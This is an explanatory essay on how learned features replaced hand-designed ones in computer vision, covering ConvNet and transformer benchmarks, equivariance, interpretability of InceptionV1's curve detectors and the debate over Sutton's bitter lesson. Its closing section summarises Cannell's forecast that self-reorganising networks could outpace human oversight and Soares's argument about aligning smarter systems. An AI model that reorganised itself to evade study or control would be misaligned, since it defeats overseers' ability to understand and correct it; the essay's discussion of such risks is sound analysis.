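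"A ConvNet for the 2020s" also reports results for versions of ConvNeXt that keep the same resolution throughout, as a plain ViT does. Trained on ImageNet alone, the three sizes reached 79.7%, 82.0% and 82.6% accuracy, compared with 79.8%, 81.8% and 82.6% for the corresponding transformers. Transformers trained on ImageNet alone no longer trailed convolutional networks, as they had in 2020. With pre-training on 14 million images, a standard ConvNeXt scored 87.5% and a Swin of the same size 87.3%. A larger ConvNeXt reached 87.8%.

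This left open whether transformers would pull ahead with much more data. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) tested this in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* with NFNets, a family of convolutional networks from 2021. They pre-trained the networks on JFT-4B, which has about 4 billion labelled images, and compared the best one with published results for transformers. The computation figures are in TPU-v4 core hours, and those for the transformers are estimates.

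| Network | Type | Core hours | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110,000 | 90.4% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

The transformers had trained on JFT-3B, an earlier version of the collection, and the NFNets were designed to run fast on TPU-v4 chips, so differences of a tenth of a point mean little. But the results contradict the common belief that convolutional networks stop being competitive on very large collections, and they suggest that the transformers' advantage in 2020 came partly from being compared with ageing ResNets.

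Smith and colleagues conclude that computation and data matter most for any "sensibly designed" model, meaning one that can represent complicated functions and trains stably. This agrees with Sutton's argument. The fully connected networks of Bachmann and colleagues had modern components and trained without difficulty, but on ImageNet alone they were 38 points behind a small ResNet. At the scales researchers have tested, a sensible design for images also seems to need some locality and weight sharing, which both convolutional networks and vision transformers have.

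### Leading designs in 2025 and 2026

Transformers are now the usual choice for large general-purpose vision models. Meta's *DINOv3* (2025) reports state-of-the-art results on a wide range of visual tasks, using the same features for each task. The main model is a vision transformer with about 7 billion weights. It learned without labels from 1.7 billion images, which *DINOv3-Diffusion Policy* (2025) calls an unprecedentedly large and diverse collection.

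Even at this scale, the developers had to design a correction to the training. The features for individual patches deteriorated during long runs, so they added a loss term called Gram anchoring, which keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier copy of the network.

Convolutional networks remain in use alongside transformers. Meta trained smaller networks, including both ConvNeXts and transformers, to imitate the large DINOv3 model. In 3D reconstruction, VGGT and its successors are transformers, but MDS-DETR, the object detector from 2026, was tested with a convolutional ResNet-50 for its image features. Smith and colleagues point out that components similar to those in vision transformers can also process text and other kinds of data, which is one reason for preferring transformers that has little to do with accuracy on images.

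### Does built-in symmetry still help at scale?

Convolution builds in one symmetry, called equivariance to translation. Shifting the image by a pixel shifts the feature map in the same way, except at the edges. (With invariance, the output would not change at all.) Other networks build in equivariance to rotation or changes of scale.

The most direct test at several scales used simulated objects instead of photographs. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict how three to ten solid objects would move and collide. Rotating, shifting or mirroring the whole scene should rotate, shift or mirror the prediction in the same way. One transformer had this symmetry built in, and the other had to learn it.

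With limited data, the network with built-in symmetry did better than the ordinary one, but the ordinary one caught up when it trained for long enough on rotated, shifted and mirrored copies of the data. With practically unlimited data but limited computation, the symmetric network did better at every compute budget, by a similar factor each time. Brehmer and colleagues suggest that built-in symmetry leaves fewer possible solutions to search, so the network can find a good one in fewer steps.

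They measured computation as the theoretical number of arithmetic operations, but two networks with the same count could differ by up to a factor of ten in training time, and the software for the symmetric network used the hardware less efficiently. The most computation they used, 10¹⁹ operations, was about a fifth of the smallest amount in the comparison of transformers and ResNets by Dosovitskiy and colleagues. The symmetry in the simulation was also exact, whereas turning a typical photograph of a street upside down produces an atypical one.

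For images, the evidence is more mixed. Building rotation into the filters of RaCo, the point detector, improved it only slightly and made it much slower. But augmentation does not always produce the intended symmetry. *Local Scale Equivariance with Latent Deep Equilibrium Canonicalizer* (2025) tested networks that label every pixel, using images in which each object was resized independently. Training on such images helped, but did not make the networks reliably consistent, even with an extra penalty for inconsistency.

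Larger networks do not necessarily learn symmetry better either. *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) compared several families of vision models and found that larger models generally did worse on one of its two measures of equivariance.

Designers can also choose something between exact symmetry and none. *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026) treats equivariance as a matter of degree. For a layer with weights W, an image x and a transformation g, such as a rotation, it measures the error as

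‖W(gx) − g(Wx)‖ / (‖W‖ · ‖x‖).

The error is zero if transforming the image before the layer gives the same result as transforming the layer's output. Dividing by the sizes of W and x prevents a network from appearing more symmetric just because its numbers are smaller.

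## Learned filters read and rewritten by hand

An ordinary convolutional network has no built-in symmetry under rotation, but training can produce filters that are rotated copies of one another. Researchers found such filters by examining trained networks neuron by neuron. Their work also tests the reviewers' complaint that a neural network gives no insight into how to design a vision system. In one case they understood a small part of a network well enough to write replacement weights by hand, but the work took months and left most of the network unexplained.

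### What AlexNet's first layer learned

The first layer is the easiest to inspect because its weights apply directly to pixels, so anyone can display each filter as a small colour picture. AlexNet's 96 first-layer filters started as random numbers. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* shows that after training they had become edges and stripes of various widths and angles, along with some coloured blobs. The striped ones resemble Gabor filters, which are similar to the wavelets in the scattering transform.

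The 48 filters on one GPU were largely insensitive to colour, while the 48 on the other responded to particular colours. This happened in every training run, whatever the random starting weights, and Krizhevsky and colleagues attribute it to the limited connections between the GPUs. Oxford's team chose a similar division for its 2012 entry, using SIFT for brightness gradients and a separate descriptor for colour.

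In this layer, training had mostly produced the kinds of filters that designers already used. This fits the later finding by Oyallon and colleagues that fixed wavelets can replace a network's first layers with little loss of accuracy.

### Zeiler and Fergus correct the design

Later layers are harder to display because their filters act on feature maps instead of pixels. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus took a strong response in a later layer and ran the network's operations backwards to show which pattern in the image had caused it.

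Zeiler and Fergus found two faults in AlexNet. The first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns, with little in between. The second layer contained regular artefacts, which they blamed on the first layer's filters moving four pixels at a time. For example, stripes that repeat every four pixels give the same response at every step, just as a uniform area does.

Zeiler and Fergus reduced the filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7, and the step from four pixels to two. A single network then had a top-5 error of 16.5%, compared with 18.1% for their copy of AlexNet. They also removed the split between GPUs, so the new filters may not account for the whole gain. They chose which settings to change by looking inside the network, but they changed only settings that people had chosen and left the filter values to training.

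### Identifying ten curve detectors

The Circuits project at OpenAI went further and tried to explain the learned values themselves. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argue that people can understand both the features in a trained network and the weights that connect them. Most of their examples come from InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They use "neuron" for a unit that produces one feature map.

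*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) tested the claim on ten neurons in layer 3b. Each seemed to respond to curves that faced a particular direction and had a radius of about 60 pixels. The network had been trained only to name objects.

The researchers first used feature visualisation, which uses backpropagation to change an image's pixels, rather than the network's weights, to maximise a chosen neuron's response. The result was always a curve, even when they set the program to favour varied images. Since the program adds only what raises the response, this shows that curves cause the neurons to respond.

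Real photographs gave less clear evidence. Many of the strongest responses of one neuron, 3b:379, came from pictures of clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. To check, Cammarata and colleagues calculated how much each neuron in the previous layer had contributed to a response by multiplying its output by its weight. For example, two neurons with outputs of 10 and 4 and weights of 2 and −3 contribute 20 and −12. The team then displayed the patterns behind these contributions, which were curves.

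Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the neuron's responses. Images he labelled as curves tended to produce the strongest responses, and curves facing another way tended to produce the most negative values. But 3b:379 responded to only 11% of images, mostly weakly, and he had noticed no curve in many of these. Clear and imperfect curves made up 55% of the neuron's output, weighted by response strength. Cammarata and colleagues attribute the other 45% to labelling errors and noise. They did find faint curves he had missed, but that is a large share to explain this way.

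Drawings gave the researchers more control. Some drawn curves made the neurons respond 24 standard deviations above the average, while colour and brightness made little difference. The response grew as the researchers gradually rounded a sharp corner into a curve. Even a barely visible change in angle or curvature could alter the response by several standard deviations.

Finally, the team rotated photographs. As one neuron's response faded, the next neuron's rose, so together the ten neurons covered most directions. They left two large gaps and some smaller ones. Neurons that respond to curves in two directions partly filled these gaps.

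### How earlier layers build a curve

In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues worked out how the network computes these responses. They sorted the neurons in the first five convolutional layers into families and traced the connections back to the input, as Rabiza recounts in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024). Gabor filters combine into rough line detectors, which combine into detectors for lines and early curves, and those combine into the curve detectors of layer 3b.

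In the last step, a 5 by 5 grid of weights connects each early curve detector to each later one. If the two detectors respond to curves in similar directions, the positive weights in the grid form a curve, so the later detector responds when short pieces of curve lie all along that curve. Early detectors for the opposite direction have negative weights along the same path.

In a simplified version, five cells along the path have a weight of 1 for the early detector that faces the same way and −1 for the one that faces the opposite way.

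| Image | Early detectors' output | Sum | After replacing negatives with zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full curve | Same direction, 2 in all five cells | 10 | 10 |
| Short piece of the curve | Same direction, 2 in two cells | 4 | 4 |
| Curve facing the other way | Opposite direction, 2 in all five cells | −10 | 0 |

The early detectors also respond weakly to curves facing the wrong way, but those in layer 3b don't, and the negative weights are a likely reason.

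The pattern of weights rotates with the direction that the neuron prefers. Anyone who understands one curve detector therefore largely understands the whole family.

For reasons that remain unexplained, the neurons respond slightly more when short lines cross the curve at right angles, like the spokes of a wheel. Curve detectors in many other networks do this too. The response may help to recognise wheels, clocks or fur, or it may be a side effect of a convenient way to compute curves. Anyone copying the design has to decide whether to include it without knowing what it is for.

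### Writing the weights by hand

To test their explanation, the team set the weights of a blank network by hand, following the rules they had inferred. Mahendran and Vedaldi had turned SIFT's known formula into network weights, but this team first had to work out the formula from a trained network. The circuit has about 50,000 weights, according to *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in this field. Because the circuit's families consist of rotated copies, a short program could fill in most of the weights from a few rules.

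*Curve Circuits* compares hand-written and trained curve detectors on the same drawn curves. The hand-written neurons responded much as the trained ones did across a range of sizes and directions. They handled colour and texture less well.

*200 COP in MI* describes researchers replacing neurons in InceptionV1 with the hand-written ones and "(mostly)" recovering the original performance, but gives no figure. It lists as an open problem how much performance such neurons can recover, particularly if they handle colour.

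Even a high figure for restored accuracy could be misleading, because if a network barely needs certain neurons, a poor replacement will also seem to restore its accuracy. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) removed neurons that responded very selectively and found only small losses in performance, and only in some cases. Comparing the responses to drawn curves is therefore a better test of the explanation, although it provides little evidence of how useful the neurons are.

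### Neurons with several meanings

The ten curve detectors are about 1% of the 1,056 neurons in InceptionV1's first five layers. The team expected to understand them in a week but spent months. They say they understood the basics at first glance, and most of the time went into checking and detail. They still could not explain many of the smaller weights.

*Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) examines 3b:379 again. In some images, one curve raises the neuron's response and another lowers it, as expected. In others, the same part of the image seems to do both, which is harder to interpret.

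Many other neurons have more than one meaning. One in a later layer of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them covers 25 pairs of meanings, which a person can't interpret individually.

In one layer, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that responds to cars, with wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer has no separate car neuron and spreads the information over several neurons that mainly respond to dogs. The researchers call this superposition and suggest that it saves neurons.

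For example, suppose neuron A responds to dogs facing left, neuron B responds to dogs facing right, and a car activates both. A later neuron can compute

max(0, A + B − 1),

which is 1 for a car and 0 for either dog. Two neurons have then stored three features. The method fails if a picture contains dogs facing both ways, so it suits features that rarely occur together.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a network spreads its features over several neurons, researchers need to look for combinations of neurons. Many now use sparse autoencoders, which LeCun was already using in 2012 to learn features without labels. Here the input is a layer's output x, and the code is a longer list of features z. One common version computes

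z = TopK(W(x − b)), and then x̂ = Vz + b,

where TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts W, V and b to make the reconstruction x̂ as close to x as possible.

In the example with dogs and cars, an autoencoder could learn the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7), with b = 0 and k = 1. A car gives the output (1, 1), which scores 1, 1 and 1.4 on the three directions. The autoencoder keeps only the 1.4, which belongs to the third feature, so that feature now represents only cars. It reconstructs the output as 1.4 × (0.7, 0.7), or about (1, 1).

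*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied this method to the network's early layers. It found curve detectors that fill gaps left by the known ones, and it split some neurons that respond to several things into clearer features. The original family was incomplete because examining single neurons could not reveal curve detectors spread across several.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) extends the search to every layer of three vision transformers: CLIP, DINOv2 and one trained on labels. Its team labelled about 6,600 features by hand. In every layer, they and 16 non-experts found the features easier to interpret than single neurons, though features in the middle layers were often too abstract to describe easily.

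The transformers also had curve detectors, which together covered all angles. Other features showed the effects of a designed step, the division of the image into a fixed grid of patches. One feature in the first layer responded to L-shaped corners, but only if the corner lay within a single patch.

The team also built circuits automatically, by estimating which features in each layer contributed most to the score for a class. They measured how faithful a circuit was by keeping its features and setting the others to typical values:

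faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with no features kept) / (full network's score − score with no features kept).

If the circuit scores 9.5, the network with no features kept scores 2, and the full network scores 10, faithfulness is (9.5 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 94%. The table gives averages over circuits of different sizes.

| Network | Random features | Selected neurons | Selected features |
|---|---|---|---|
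| ViT trained on labels | 30.2% | 61.4% | 94.1% |
| DINOv2 | 27.5% | 42.8% | 85.1% |
| CLIP | 27.0% | 32.4% | 82.3% |

Finding a circuit takes a few seconds per image, compared with months for the curve detectors, but the explanation is much less complete. The method averages each feature over the whole image and skips the details of attention, so it doesn't show how the network combines information from different parts of the image. Removing a circuit's features in one layer reduced the activity of its later features by only about 54%, so much of that activity must come from outside the circuit. The team showed that such a circuit can help people find and correct a classifier's reliance on misleading clues, but nobody could write the network's weights from it.

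Automatic methods can also produce explanations that are too large to read. Andrade (2025) pruned a network separately for each category and kept 90.9% of its accuracy on average, but roughly half the network remained. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) had already warned that a diagram traced back to the pixels might be too big to understand.

### Insight and its cost

People can learn about vision from a trained network, so the reviewers were wrong if they meant otherwise. Curve detectors were predictable, but the Circuits team also found neurons it had not expected, which respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other. These neurons seem to help find the edges of objects in front of a blurred background, and a designer could adopt the same rule.

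Researchers have even used networks to predict what to look for in brains. Neuroscience News' *AI Models Predict New Vision Mechanisms in Real Brains* describes newly discovered neurons with two parts that respond best to different levels of detail. One part responds to textures, and the other responds only to precisely arranged patterns, such as the nose and mouth of a face.

A design recovered from a trained network isn't necessarily better than one people would have written without it. Cammarata and colleagues used the curve neurons they had studied to trace outlines in photographs, but thought conventional algorithms built for the task would probably do better.

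Small networks are not always easier to explain either. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers describe failing to understand networks trained on the MNIST digits. They suspect that superposition is the cause, but also consider that small networks may not form clear features. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* concludes that the field must solve many problems before it can deliver most of the hoped-for benefits.

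So far, researchers have rebuilt learned features by hand, in working form, only where the features were simple, close to the pixels and repeated at many angles. Even then, a network had to learn the features first, and people then needed months to understand them.

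## Competing lessons drawn from the transition

Researchers disagree about what the move from SIFT to learned features implies for other problems. Some conclude that methods that can use growing amounts of computation will always beat methods with built-in human knowledge. Others answer that researchers still build in human knowledge, but through the network's architecture and training data instead of the features. Both sides have applied their conclusions to robotics, language and the safety of future AI systems.

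### Sutton's bitter lesson

The best-known argument is Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, looks back over 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that use a lot of computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin".

Sutton reasons from the falling price of computation. A researcher with a fixed amount of computing power can improve a program mainly by adding knowledge of the problem. But if the price halves every two years, the same money buys 32 times as much computation after ten years, and a method that can use it will overtake one that can't. He adds that built-in knowledge tends to complicate programs, which makes it harder for them to benefit from more computation.

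Sutton finds the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. Researchers build in what they know, which is satisfying and helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a breakthrough comes from people who scaled up search or learning instead. He writes that early vision methods looked for edges, generalized cylinders (a family of simple solid shapes) or SIFT features, but that "today all this is discarded" and modern networks use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances".

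This fits image classification fairly well. In the year AlexNet won, Oxford's team reported that the performance of Fisher vectors was levelling off. However, Oyallon and colleagues later came close to the accuracy of a fully trained ResNet by putting trained layers on top of fixed wavelets, so the hand-designed first layers were not what held accuracy back. SIFT was also still widely used for 3D reconstruction in 2019, and it remains the standard choice in COLMAP.

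Sutton's advice also conflicts with his example of convolutional networks. He wants researchers to build in only methods that can discover simple ideas about space, objects or symmetries, not the ideas themselves. Convolution builds in both a simple idea about space and a symmetry. Vision transformers, released the following year, come closer to what he recommends, but updated convolutional networks have matched them with similar amounts of computation.

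Readers have taken two claims from "The Bitter Lesson". Rogers calls them soft and hard in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*. The soft claim is that methods relying on computation have historically beaten methods relying on human knowledge. The hard claim is that scale is all anyone needs. The poor ImageNet results of fully connected networks count against the hard claim, at least at the scales tested so far.

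Vision researchers have moved in the direction Sutton describes. In *Learning the Bitter Lesson*, Yousefi and Collins (2024) had language models assess 20 years of titles and abstracts from a leading vision conference, and found a trend towards general-purpose learning and greater use of computation. Abstracts only show what researchers chose to work on, so the trend doesn't establish whether the choice was right.

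### Brooks on where the human work went

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton's essay six days later in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that every success so far had needed a great deal of human ingenuity. His first example was convolution, which people designed to let a network recognise an object anywhere in the picture. He expected that training would cost many times more if a network had to learn this for itself.

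AlexNet's first layer would need more than a million times as many weights if it were fully connected instead of convolutional, which supports Brooks. Vision transformers do not fit his prediction. They drop most of convolution's structure, yet with enough training images they needed less computation than the ResNets of the time. They avoid the extra computation partly by sharing weights between patches, which is also a human design.

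Brooks also argues that large training sets hide human work. He describes a network that misclassified a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. People would not make this mistake, he writes, because they know stop signs are red and can judge an object's colour under different lighting. A designer could build in a step that corrects for lighting, or could collect and label enough images for the network to learn the correction. Brooks thinks the second option builds in knowledge just as much as the first, and calls it "sleight of hand" to say otherwise.

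The random colour shifts in AlexNet's training images are a good example of what he means.

But the two kinds of work differ. The people who labelled ImageNet could recognise a weasel without being able to explain how, and nobody had managed to write that knowledge as a formula. Labels therefore let researchers use knowledge they could not build in directly. Some later networks, such as DINOv3, were trained without labels, although people still had to design the training.

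More broadly, Brooks argues that a fair comparison of methods has to count the energy, money and computing power they need, as well as the human effort. He points out that self-driving cars use about 2,500 watts for computation while a human brain uses 20, that only very large companies can afford to train some networks, and that chips are no longer improving as fast as they did.

### Knowledge that rules out only wrong answers

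The first commenter on Brooks's post thought both men were right. The commenter argued that SIFT and HOG taught vision researchers that designing descriptors by hand works less well than learning large banks of filters. But the commenter also thought researchers still need better ways to build knowledge into a network's structure, and that the difficulty is doing so in a way that "constrains incorrect solutions but not correct solutions". The commenter expected some constraints to be too hard to write down, so the best systems would always combine designed knowledge with learning from examples.

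Asking whether a designed rule can exclude correct answers is more useful than asking whether a system contains human knowledge. The epipolar constraint passes this test. If the scene is still and the cameras are accurately modelled, any match off the epipolar line is wrong, so the constraint removes correct matches only because of measurement error. Non-maximum suppression fails because it can delete correct boxes. Ignoring rotation altogether would also fail on handwritten digits, since an upside-down 6 looks like a 9.

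The test is easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. Lowe had good reasons for summarising a patch by its gradients, and only later experiments showed how much useful information SIFT left out. The commenter admits that it is "not at all obvious" how to find constraints of the right kind.

### Architecture as the new feature engineering

Stephen Merity, a machine learning researcher, had made part of Brooks's argument three years earlier. His *In deep learning, architecture engineering is the new feature engineering* (2016) accepts that AlexNet removed many hand-designed features, but argues that people now put similar effort into designing networks. Whenever they fix part of the layout so that training cannot change it, they are in effect writing a feature by hand.

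His example is the screen of the computer game Dota 2. The middle shows the game world, a small map sits in one corner, and other areas display numbers such as health and gold. A convolutional network applies the same filters to every area. It cannot learn that the map needs smaller filters, or that digit detectors are wasted on the game world.

Merity thought that a fully connected network might learn to use only nearby pixels if its training pushed unneeded weights to zero, but that this would be slow and need more data. He added that pushing weights towards zero would itself build in human knowledge. Neyshabur's 2020 experiment supported most of this, since the network learned local connections but had to be very large. Merity also mentioned a Google DeepMind method that evolved an approximate form of weight sharing, though only on very simple datasets.

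Merity goes too far in claiming that most architectures are as specific to one task as the old features were. The University of Jena's method of searching for a dog's eyes and nose was useful only for dogs. AlexNet's architecture, designed to classify photographs, also worked for detecting objects and matching patches. Transformers are more general still, since nearly the same components process images and text. People still design architectures, but one design now serves many more purposes. Merity himself calls designing architectures more general than designing features, and an important step forward.

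### LeCun and Manning on innate structure

In February 2018, LeCun debated built-in structure with Christopher Manning, a Stanford researcher who works on language. According to Abigail See (2018), who moderated, both considered structure necessary, but Manning called it a "necessary good" and LeCun a "necessary evil".

Manning argued that the right structure lets a system learn more from less data, and at a higher level of abstraction. For instance, because sentences contain phrases within phrases, he thought language networks should have the same nested structure. He conceded that the right assumptions are hard to choose in practice, and that networks with nested structure had had mixed success. He thought plentiful data and computation had misdirected his field by favoring simple systems that learn superficially.

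LeCun replied that any built-in assumption will be wrong for some of the data. Although convolutional networks were his best-known work, he guessed that they might be obsolete within ten years. He claimed that convolution is mainly an aid to training, and that a similar network without it would work just as well but take longer to train. He said the brain has no innate convolutional structure, yet it learns to detect edges at various angles much as a convolutional network does. Better methods of learning without labels could therefore make such structure unnecessary.

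Experiments since then have partly supported him. d'Ascoli and colleagues concluded that the constraints of convolution matter mainly early in training. But a network that lacks them from the start may need more than extra training time. Li and colleagues proved that a fully connected network can also need far more examples than a convolutional one.

LeCun's guess could still come true by 2028. Transformers have become the usual choice for large vision models, but convolutional networks are still in use.

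### Hybrids in chess and vision

Sutton's first example of the bitter lesson is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Sutton says it won by massive search, against the wishes of researchers who had tried to build in an understanding of chess. Michael Nielsen, a scientist who describes himself as an outsider to the field, points out in notes on Sutton's essay that Deep Blue used both search and built-in chess knowledge. It examined about 200 million positions per second and judged them with roughly 8,000 features, many based on expert knowledge.

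One of these features concerned rooks, which are stronger on a column that no pawn blocks. If a pawn blocked the column but might leave it by capturing an enemy pawn, Deep Blue gave the rook about half the bonus for an open column. Its designers considered this feature critical in the second game against Kasparov.

AlphaZero later played better without such features, learning only from the rules and games against itself. Nielsen accepts this as evidence for Sutton's view, but objects that "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred. He guesses that AlphaZero's method would have lost badly to Deep Blue on 1997 computers. Knowing which method will win in the end is therefore little help to a researcher choosing one for the next five or ten years.

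Some hybrids of learned and hand-designed components have lasted longer than others in computer vision. Part models with learned features soon gave way to R-CNN and its successors, but combining a neural network with bundle adjustment still produced some of the best 3D reconstructions in 2026.

Danilo Rezende, a DeepMind researcher quoted by Nielsen, thinks the bitter lesson applies more where human knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. That may explain the difference. Nobody has an exact formula for how the positions of a dog's parts vary between photographs, and a quadratic penalty was only a convenient guess, whereas the projection of a point through a pinhole has an exact formula, which leaves training much less to improve.

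### Is 3D geometry a hand-crafted idea?

Vision researchers still disagree about how far to take Sutton's advice. Brown University's *The flavor of the bittersweet lesson for computer vision* (2026) responds to a post by Vincent Sitzmann, who expects much of today's computer vision to be absorbed into networks that map images directly to actions. Sitzmann counts 3D representations among the hand-crafted ideas that Sutton warns against in his bitter lesson.

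The Brown post replies that 3D is a measurable property of the world. Doctors treat a CT scan as raw data, even though a computer reconstructs it from X-rays, and a 3D model made from photographs could be treated the same way. The post distinguishes an object's shape, which is a physical fact, from the way a program stores it, such as a cloud of points or a mesh of triangles. People choose the storage format, and training might find a better one.

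It also suggests that networks learn more efficiently from 3D data. DUSt3R and VGGT trained on 8 to 20 million pairs of images and 3D points, while image generators train on billions of images. This evidence is weak because the networks do different jobs and because, as the post notes, DUSt3R and VGGT also benefited from earlier training on ordinary images.

The results for large photo collections are a stronger argument for keeping the geometry. Bundle adjustment belongs to both of the categories Sutton contrasts, human knowledge and methods that improve with scale. In tests by Pan and colleagues, extra tourist photographs helped the SIFT pipeline, with its hand-written equations, but made the network π³ less accurate.

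### Sutton and Brooks since 2019

Many people took the success of large language models as proof that Sutton was right, but Sutton himself is less sure. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he says that these models use massive computation but also absorb a great deal of human knowledge from their training text. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson.

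Patel asked why researchers could not start with human knowledge and add learning from experience later. Sutton answered that they could in principle, but that in practice this "has always turned out to be bad", perhaps because people become attached to the approach they started with. Trask objects in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson* that relearning discarded inherited knowledge takes an enormous amount of computation.

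The history of computer vision does not support the claim that removing designed structure always improves results. MDS-DETR, for example, improved slightly on earlier detectors by turning the old hand-written rule for suppressing duplicate detections into a trainable step.

Sutton still holds that general methods such as search and learning "have just totally won" the old argument in AI. But he told Patel that the bitter lesson is an observation about one 70-year period and need not hold for the next 70 years. In a lecture at MIT in May 2026, he repeated his vision example, saying that networks that learned to process images beat programs with hand-written edge detection. According to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he predicted that future textbooks would allow for building in some good knowledge of a problem but emphasize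 systems that develop their own.

Brooks has moved some way towards Sutton's view. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he writes that learned systems "undeniably worked much better" and that leaving as much as possible to learning was critical. In 2019 he had criticised networks for having no built-in way to correct colours for lighting. He now lists that correction among the things researchers had to give up before image labelling could succeed.

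He still denies that these systems learned everything from raw data. He argues that in each case engineers had first put the data into a form that suited learning.

| Data | What people designed before the main training |
|---|---|
| Speech | Sampling the sound, cutting it into overlapping frames of about 25 milliseconds, and splitting these into frequency bands |
| Images | Arranging the camera's stream of numbers into a grid, then applying convolution |
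| Text | Procedures that split it into about 50,000 kinds of word or word part, and turn each into a long list of numbers |
| Touch | Nothing comparable |

Brooks wrote his essay because of the last row. Companies such as Figure and Tesla want to teach humanoid robots to use their hands by training them on videos of people at work. Brooks thinks this will fail because video does not record touch. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch. In one experiment he cites, a woman took seven seconds to pick up and light a match, and about four times as long after an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips.

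Vision transformers weaken the part of this argument about images. Brooks calls convolution a detailed replication of parts of the brain, yet these networks have done equally well without most of it. The point about touch does not depend on convolution, because it concerns missing information rather than missing structure. A network may learn that neighbouring pixels are related, but it can't recover a force that no sensor measured. Similarly, VGGT cannot use details lost when a program shrinks its photographs.

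Brooks predicts that profitable humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away. Scientific American contrasts this with the view of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said in March 2025 that such robots were a few years away.

### Predictions about AI safety

Writers on AI safety have used the replacement of SIFT as a precedent for what might happen to the remaining designed parts of AI systems. Cannell's *DL towards the unaligned Recursive Self-Optimization attractor* (2021) describes a cycle in which people make a design more and more complicated until a simpler, more general one replaces it and relies more on training. Convolutional networks displaced SIFT and HOG in this way, and transformers then spread from language into other fields.

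People still designed the networks' architecture and the rule for updating their weights. Cannell predicted that networks would begin to reorganise both on their own during the 2020s. If they did, people could no longer make a system safe by designing its architecture, and efforts to understand how networks work internally would fail because the networks would change faster than anyone could study them. People would then control a system mainly through the data and surroundings it learns from.

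A commenter replied that such systems might be easier to understand, because their parts would have to exchange information in consistent forms and different parts might specialise, as regions of the brain do. Cannell answered that the post described something of a worst case, and that the outcome would depend on how fast systems grow more complex, how much it costs to understand them, and how much people are willing to spend.

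The history of computer vision supports only the first part of this forecast. Training replaced hand-set filters, region proposals and part positions. But transformers did not displace convolutional networks the way convolutional networks had displaced SIFT for classification, and designers of detectors later brought back anchors in a more flexible form. Liu and colleagues developed ConvNeXt by modifying a ResNet by hand, one step at a time. In the vision systems covered here, backpropagation set the weights within a layout fixed beforehand, much as it did in LeCun's digit readers in 1989.

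Cannell's concern about the effort needed for understanding has better support. Lowe could explain SIFT in a single paper, while the Circuits team needed months to explain ten curve detectors, and the faster automatic methods explain much less.

In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares (2023) argues that AI "used to be a science" because researchers were trying to work out how minds operate. In his account, they failed, accepted the bitter lesson, and now mostly train enormous networks without understanding them. He thinks that without such understanding, people have little hope of aligning AI systems smarter than themselves, that is, of getting those systems to pursue what people intend.

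In one reply, a commenter finds it odd to say that AI became less scientific just when researchers first had working systems to study. The commenter compares the researchers to the Wright brothers, who discovered that much of the accepted theory of flight was wrong and gathered their own measurements with gliders.

Soares's history fits computer vision poorly. Lowe borrowed an idea from a model of the visual cortex, but his aim was to recognise objects, and he chose most of SIFT's details by testing which settings worked best. Researchers were already choosing methods by benchmark scores well before 2012. When they gave up SIFT, they lost a method whose steps Lowe could justify one by one, though his justifications explained a formula rather than how people see.

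Soares also argues that understanding a network helps people make it more powerful, perhaps before it helps them make it safe. In a small example from vision, Zeiler and Fergus looked inside AlexNet, found faults in its first two layers, and produced a more accurate network.

Soares suggests that one sign of real understanding is being able to write small programs by hand that do part of what a trained system does, and that nobody knew how to write before. The hand-written curve detectors meet only the first condition, because programmers already knew how to trace curves.
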